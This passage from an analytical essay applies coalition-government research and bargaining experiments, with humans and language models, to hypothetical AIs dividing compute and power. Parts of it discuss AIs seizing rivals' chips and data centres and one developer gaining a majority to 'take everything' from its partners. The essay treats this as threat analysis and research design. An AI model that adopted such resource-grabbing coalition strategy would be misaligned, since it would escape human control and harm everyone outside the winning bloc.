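The last two columns are calculations, not observed averages, but the assumptions behind them seem about right. Applied to the mix of governments in Western Europe, these assumptions imply that 61 percent of governments fall early and that the average government lasts 64 percent of its term, which is close to what Bergmann and colleagues found.

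Dodd's prediction fails here, because minimal winning coalitions are no safer than oversized ones and only slightly safer than minority governments of several parties. A government's safety depends most on whether it needs partners at all.

The model also controls for the government's seat share and number of parties, which is a problem because these partly define the types. In a second version with different controls, the hazard is 3.8 for minimal winning coalitions and 2.8 for oversized ones. That would fit the insurance theory, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

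A government's type also predicts its lifetime poorly without information about the country. Norway's governments, mostly single-party minority governments, lasted 76 percent of the time available to them, while Italy's, mostly oversized coalitions, lasted 36 percent. Norway's constitution doesn't allow early elections, which removes one of the two risks.

### Why partners turn down better offers

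Successful raids on governments are less common than the empty core suggests. Only 38 percent of the governments in Bergmann and colleagues' data were replaced between elections. Even that figure overstates how often raids succeed, because it includes changes of prime minister in which the same parties stayed in office. According to Müller and colleagues, Pedrazzani and Zucchini found that new governments are often very similar to the ones they replace.

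Parliamentary rules give governments some protection. Germany, Spain, Belgium and Israel have a *constructive vote of no confidence*, under which parliament can remove a government only by choosing its successor at the same time. In *Staying Alive*, Improta estimates that this rule reduces the hazard by 68 percent. But only four of the 21 countries have the rule, and Belgium and Israel adopted it only in 1994 and 2001, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of these countries' other features.

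The rule also doesn't solve the problem the theory describes. Parties that offer a member of the government a better deal already have a successor in mind, so they could pass a constructive vote. The rule stops only majorities that agree on removing a government but not on what should replace it. This may be why it seems to matter most when extreme parties are strong. Bergmann and colleagues found that as those parties gain seats, the risk of replacement falls sharply where the constitution requires a constructive vote, but only slightly where a simple vote of no confidence is enough.

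In some countries, parliament has to approve a new government in an *investiture vote* before it takes office. Bergmann and colleagues found that the risk of replacement in these countries was about 1.5 times as high when extreme parties had 15 percent of the seats as when they had almost none. When extreme parties are strong, the effect is therefore the opposite of what would be expected, since the vote should protect the existing government by making it harder to replace. *The Investiture Vote and Government Formation and Survival in Parliamentary Democracies*, by Cheibub, Martin and Rasch, treats the consequences of such votes as an unresolved question.

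Elections may be a stronger deterrent. If the prime minister can call one, a party that threatens to leave may have to face the voters before it can join a new government. The threat of an election can work even if none is held. Müller and colleagues cite Schleiter and Bucur's finding that coalition leaders who can dissolve parliament are more likely to return to power.

Renegotiating also takes time, but the delay alone deters a developer less than a small risk of being outbid later. Suppose OpenAI is guaranteed half of a prize that the developers share over four years, and Anthropic and Meta offer it 60 percent to change partners. If the new deal takes three months to negotiate and nobody receives anything until then, OpenAI would still get 56 percent of the total. But it would get nothing if Google DeepMind then outbid it for its place in the new coalition, so it should accept only if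 it is at least 89 percent sure that the coalition will last.

Parties can reduce such risks by negotiating carefully before taking office. Improta found that governments with a written coalition agreement had a 41 percent lower hazard of ending, and that governments lasted longer if they took longer to form. These results may partly reflect trust, since parties that expect to stay together have more reason to write a detailed agreement. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study by Damgaard, who found that written agreements did little to keep governments in office, while strong commitments to vote together helped them avoid ending in conflict.

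*Working through the issues* (2016) examines 299 coalitions in 24 European countries and finds that disagreements were less likely to end a coalition if its parties cared about a wider range of issues. It suggests this is because such parties have more room to negotiate once they have made the easy compromises.

A party that breaks up a government may find it harder to get into the next one. Müller and colleagues report that Tavits found former partners tend to exclude defectors from later coalitions, and that Warwick found defectors seem to have less bargaining power even with other parties. Parties that have governed together successfully tend to prefer each other as partners.

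### Which of these would AIs have?

AIs on a council set up by treaty could have most of these protections. The treaty could require a constructive vote to change the governing coalition, and fix the dates on which members renegotiate. It could also keep each member's number of votes constant between those dates, as elections do for parties. Without a treaty, one AI could buy chips or take over another's data centre at any time, so a safe coalition might become unsafe within a day.

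AIs might be able to renegotiate much more easily than political parties can. If two AIs can work out a new deal in minutes, each can compare offers continually, which would make coalitions less stable. Moving chips, electricity or control over weapons would still take time, so an AI that agreed to switch sides might have to wait to receive anything. Its old partners could use that time to retaliate or make a better offer.

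Reputation could effectively deter defection among AIs that keep complete records of each other's behaviour, although an AI might escape a bad reputation by handing its resources to a successor with a different name. Reputation also deters an AI only if it will need partners again, and it might not need them after a permanent division of resources.

The most important difference is that a party that loses office keeps its seats. It can make offers to the government's members the next day, and it may be back in government a few years later. This makes losing tolerable, and it means a party tempted to change sides has to worry about the partner it would leave behind. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could seize all of Google DeepMind's chips, Google DeepMind would have nothing left to make a counteroffer with, and OpenAI would have one less reason to refuse the 60 percent.

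Anthropic and Meta would have to be careful, however, because captured chips could make OpenAI too strong for them. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have 2,198,000 H100e between them. If OpenAI took 60 percent of these chips and Anthropic and Meta took 20 percent each, OpenAI would have 3,062,000 H100e, about 2,000 short of half of the five developers' total. With 61 percent, it would have a majority and could take everything from its two partners.

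## Experiments with people and with language models

Researchers can't easily tell from parliaments whether votes or bargaining power determine payoffs, because a party with more seats usually also has more ways to complete a majority. In a laboratory, they can give some players more votes without changing which coalitions can win. If those players then get larger payoffs, people must be responding to the vote counts themselves.

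### More votes, same power

*Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) tested almost exactly the game with shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent. Groups of three students divided $30 by majority rule. Each student had 33 votes in some groups, while in others two had 45 votes and one had 9, so any two could still win. The rules followed the Baron–Ferejohn model, and the $30 didn't shrink when a proposal failed. The main versions involved 78 students, who played ten rounds in changing groups, and 45 of them came back for a second session.

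Here is the average share that proposers kept when their proposals passed:

| Votes | Chance of proposing | Baron–Ferejohn prediction | Gamson's law | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33, 33, 33 | Equal | 67% | 50% | 49% | 55% |
| 45, 45, 9 | Equal | 67% | 62% | 52% | 51% |
| 45, 45, 9 | In proportion to votes | 67% | 78% | 52% | 52% |

Proposers kept about half in every version. Having 45 votes instead of 9 made little difference to what they asked for. When everyone was equally likely to propose, students with 45 votes asked for 53 percent on average in the first session and those with 9 asked for 48. In the second session, the gap was one percentage point.

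The proposer's bonus was also much smaller than predicted, because students rejected at least 97 percent of offers below a third and many slightly higher ones. Given how people voted, a proposer earned the most on average by offering a partner 45 to 50 percent. Voters cared about their own share and paid little attention to how much the proposer kept or whether someone else got nothing.

Making delay expensive changed this only a little. In another version with equal votes, each rejection halved the money. The model predicts that the proposer will keep 83 percent, but experienced student proposers kept 59 percent.

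The model was better at predicting who would join. When the chance of proposing depended on votes, experienced students with 45 votes included the student with 9 votes in 77 percent of their proposals and the other student with 45 votes in 47 percent (some proposals included both). The model predicts 90 and 10 percent, so it was right about which student would be included more often. A small AI could be invited often for the same reason, but only 15 students played this version in the second session.

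### How Gamson's law can appear by accident

Frechette and colleagues also analysed their results the way political scientists analyse cabinets, by fitting a line that predicts each player's share of the money from its share of the coalition's votes. For the first session they got:

share of the money = 0.27 + 0.37 × share of the coalition's votes

This looks like a weak form of Gamson's law, although votes had hardly affected what the students asked for. The researchers then simulated players who follow the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly, so that everyone accepts a third regardless of votes, and the slope was 0.40. Players with more votes propose more often in these games, and the proposer keeps the larger part, so votes appear to raise the share a player will accept even though they don't.

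Some studies of cabinets leave out the constant and add a separate term for the proposer. In the simulated games, this method shows almost no advantage for proposers, even though each proposer keeps two-thirds of the money.

Some of the evidence for Gamson's law could therefore arise because large parties lead most coalition talks. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the slope for real cabinets is about 0.8, twice as steep as in the simulation. Frechette and colleagues suggest that seats are also a fair approximation to bargaining power in parliaments with many parties. But Cutler and colleagues found that seats predict the division of ministries even when voting weight is held constant, so this explanation is incomplete too.

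### Sharing the winnings inside a bloc

*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) describes a later experiment by the same team, which found a condition under which extra votes did bring extra money. Three students, two with two votes each and one with a single vote, divided $50. They took turns saying how much they wanted until a majority's demands fitted within the total.

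When students kept everything their bloc won, experienced players got about the same whether they had one vote or two. In another version, students with two votes took home only half of their bloc's winnings, as if another member had received the rest, and they got larger shares for their blocs. Of the one-vote students in minimal winning coalitions, 55 percent got a share closer to a third, the share proportional to their votes, than to a half. This fell to 27 percent in the second session and to zero in the last five rounds of that session.

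The students seem to have been comparing what each person would take home. That could be one reason cabinets are proportional, since a party has to share its ministries among its members. For AIs, this comparison would matter only if an AI had to divide its winnings among many claimants, such as copies with separate goals, and its partners thought those claimants deserved equal treatment. Even among people, the effect mostly wore off with practice.

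### What happens when a voter joins

Luxembourg's theoretical voting power rose when new states joined the European Economic Community. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) tested whether such gains earn a voter more money. They had 160 students at the University of Nottingham bargain in groups of three or four, with each group dividing 120 points. Anyone could make or change a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect.

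In each of the three games, one strong player had three votes and two weak players had two each. The table gives the strong player's points.

| Game | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | In proportion to votes | Actual average, all ten rounds | Actual average, last four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 120 | 80 | 51 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 40 | 40 | 51 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
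| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 40 | 50 | 45 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

Adding a fourth player to the first game removes the strong player's veto. The weak players' average rose from 19.7 to 27.3 points, although they now shared the prize with one more person. The strong player's average was 13.5 points higher in the four-player game than in the second game. The Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices predict both of these gains from adding a player, while the nucleolus predicts only the weak players' gain.

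The experiment also gives unusually clear evidence that a player's alternatives affect its share within a coalition. When the strong player teamed up with one weak player, the strong player got about 60 points in the second game and 69 in the third. The two brought the same votes to both games, so Gamson's law predicts the same division, 72 to 48. But the weak player's other options differed. In the second game it could win with the other weak player alone, while in the third those two also needed the newcomer.

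None of the theories predicted how well the strong player would do in the four-player game. Its 68.9 points are 57 percent of the prize, while the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts 36 percent if players propose in proportion to their votes. The newcomer averaged less than one point in the last four rounds. The two weak players and the newcomer could have won together, but they did so in only 8 of 160 games, probably because three people take longer to agree than two and the first successful proposal ends the game.

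The same handicap would hurt Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI in the five-developer example, because all their minimal winning coalitions have three members. If three-member deals are harder to arrange, each of them should expect less than the one-seventh of the prize that the bargaining model predicts. AIs that can negotiate with many partners at once might not have this problem.

In the second game, where all three players have equal power, the strong player averaged 46.2 points and the weak players 36.9. At least part of this gap came from a trivial detail, such as a label or a position on the screen, rather than from votes. One of the weak players did about as well as the strong one, and pairs that split the points evenly included the player labelled 2 more than twice as often as the player labelled 3, even though both had two votes.

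Groups reached deals easily in all three games, and none took longer than two and a quarter minutes. This was true even in the two games with an empty core, where someone could always have made a better offer. Their speed doesn't show that the coalitions were stable, because the rules made each deal final as soon as it had enough votes.

### Learning to ignore votes

Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, studied the mistaken belief that more votes always mean more power. Groups of five divided 150 tokens under Baron–Ferejohn rules. In one version each player had one vote and a proposal needed three. In another the players had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and needed 18. Any three players could win in both versions, and no two could. (The five developers are in the same position if an AI's strength is the square root of its compute.)

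At first, players with more votes earned more. Over 20 games, these differences became small or disappeared. Players learned more slowly when the situation was more complex, and faster when they had a break halfway through.

The players overcorrected in one respect. The chance that the player with nine votes was included in someone else's proposal fell from 85.5 percent in the first ten games to 66.7 percent in the last ten. Proposers probably began to avoid players with many votes because those players kept rejecting offers that others would have accepted. By then, an extra vote reduced what a player earned from other people's proposals. An AI with a large share of resources could lose out in the same way if it overestimated its importance.

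Real strength can also be a handicap if the winners decide how to divide the prize later. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke reports an experiment in which players could form a winning coalition before they knew how it would split the prize. Greater voting power could then be a disadvantage, because it could make a player too strong when the members divided the prize. The same reasoning underlies Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which the strongest player may find no safe partners, and it seems to affect people's behaviour even when they can lose only money.

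### What language models have done so far

None of the experiments described here gave language models unequal votes and a prize to divide as they liked, though other experiments may have done so. So these studies can't show whether models' payoffs would follow their votes or their bargaining power, but they do provide some evidence about how models propose, vote and change sides.

The closest work is Ali's, in which three representatives had one vote each and chose among fixed plans that gave their groups different numbers of points. In the final experiment, copies of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games in which a plan needed all three votes to pass. The proposer's favourite plan benefited two groups and harmed the third, whose representative always voted against it. Two other plans benefited everyone. The proposer offered one of those in six games, even though the third representative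 had asked for one every time. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one that benefited everyone in 31 games.

The models were much better at voting than at proposing. Every offer that benefited all three groups passed, while the students in the other experiments rejected many offers that, in theory, they should have accepted. But the models had instructions to get the most for their own group, and they saw each offer next to what they would get if it failed. It is unclear whether they would accept offers as readily without those instructions and that comparison.

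In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which were by then about two years old or older. Agents with different levels of skill in mathematics, facts and logic each chose a team. When a prompt led them through the choice step by step, 73.2 percent of cases ended with teams that no agent preferred to leave, compared with 41.8 percent for an ordinary prompt. The agents had no votes, and a formula split each team's value equally among its members, so there was nothing to bargain over.

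The formula is also a strange test of coalition building, because the agents in the paper's worked example have no reason to join a team. Two agents who work together get 0.10 each, and all three together get 0.02 each, but by the same formula each would get at least 0.30 alone.

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open models proposed laws on AI and voted for one proposal in each round. The model whose proposal won got ten points. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Every model had one vote and was equally pivotal, so the difference in wins probably depended on how persuasive the proposals were.

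Alliances in these mixed groups were loose, with agents joining or leaving the winning bloc between consecutive rounds 39 percent of the time. This switching may not have been strategic, because an agent that joined the winning bloc at random in 27 percent of rounds would switch just as often.

Hota and Jokinen also tested groups of five copies of the same model, which is relevant to whether copies count as one player. Copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87 percent of the time, so they didn't vote as a bloc. But they may still have been cooperating, because every agent gets five points if no proposal wins. Five copies that all vote for themselves therefore earn 25 points between them, while a winning proposal earns only ten.

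In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the 2019 coalition talks in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained versions of the model Gemma 3 on the parties' manifestos and had them negotiate policy on 22 topics. Parties earned points for each of their policies in the final agreement, with fewer points for weakened ones. The nationalist party N-VA, the largest in the coalition, came first in all three simulations.

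This can't separate the effect of votes from that of power, because N-VA has the most of both. The design also partly determined the result, because the model acting as formateur was N-VA's own, though instructed to be neutral, and it received every party's Penrose–Banzhaf index. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties even when it had the indices, so telling a model how powerful each party is may not be enough to make it bargain accordingly.

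### Would models copy human habits?

Language models learn from human text and may copy how people divide resources, but people do this differently in different settings. Parties in coalition governments divide cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats, while students in laboratory experiments mostly split the money about evenly with whoever they needed for a deal. A small AI would therefore get much more if models copied the students than if they copied the parties. The models' training text also covers voting power, so some models could probably recognise a textbook example and give the textbook answer.

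The wording of a prompt might determine whether a model divides gains in proportion to resources or equally. If the prompt describes C's resources as "10 percent of the chips", a tenth of the gains sounds like a fair return on a contribution. If it describes them as votes and adds that any two players together can win, an equal share sounds just as natural.

Some evidence suggests that models bargain differently from people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a group trading game. People proposed trades that looked fairer. The models made more cautious offers that left other models a substantial part of the gains, and those models accepted them more often. The game had no majority voting and both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would treat a partner with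 few votes.

People and models also differ in how they gain experience. People needed about ten games to stop overvaluing votes. A model that starts each negotiation without a record of earlier ones can't learn this way and might repeat a beginner's mistake indefinitely. However, a developer could train it on thousands of bargaining games, with rewards for larger payoffs, and it would then have more experience than any student. A general-purpose model in its first negotiation therefore seems fairly likely to show some human habit, though it is hard to say which. A model trained to win negotiations probably wouldn't keep a habit that lowered its payoffs.

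### A test with 45, 45 and 10 votes

A simple experiment could test whether having more votes gets a model more points even when any two models can form a majority. Three copies of a model divide 100 points and need 51 of the 100 votes to approve a division. They have 45, 45 and 10 votes in half of the games, and 34, 33 and 33 in the other half. In both cases, any two copies have enough votes. All three should be equally likely to propose a division, because otherwise an effect of proposing could be mistaken for an effect of votes, as it was in the analysis of the students' games.

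C's average payoff alone would not identify the rule the agents were following. If it is 33 points under both sets of weights, the agents may have understood that C is as powerful as A and B, or may just have given everyone a third. A third set of games can separate these explanations by keeping the weights of 45, 45 and 10 but requiring 56 votes, which makes C a dummy.

| What payoffs follow | C's average, [51; 45, 45, 10] | C's average, [51; 34, 33, 33] | C's average, [56; 45, 45, 10] |
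| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Votes, with all three sharing | 10 | 33 | 10 |
| Votes, with only a winning pair sharing | 12 | 33 | 0 |
| Equal shares for everyone | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The third row assumes that every pair able to win is equally likely to form. Agents that always split evenly with one partner would match the first row, so the experimenter should also record how much proposers keep.

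The labels need shuffling between games, because people treated players 2 and 3 so differently. Half of the agents could also receive a list of the winning coalitions. If C earned more when its partners had the list, its lower payoff without the list would come from their failure to work out who can win. Ali's results make that mistake plausible. If the list made no difference, a preference for proportional shares would be a better explanation.

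Further versions could give the agents a record of earlier games, or describe their weights as chips instead of votes. They could also vary the timing, with some agents choosing a partner before dividing the points and others doing both at once. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) study the conflict between power and proportional shares among people and connect it to when partners commit to each other.

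The experiment would need many games, because C gets nothing whenever A and B agree without it. If winning pairs split the points evenly, 400 games with each set of weights would be enough to estimate the change in C's average payoff to within about three points. That is precise enough to distinguish 33 points from 12, and perhaps to detect a much weaker tendency for payoffs to follow votes. The results would apply only to the model and prompts tested, so researchers should repeat the experiment with several models, including games in which A, B and C come from different developers.
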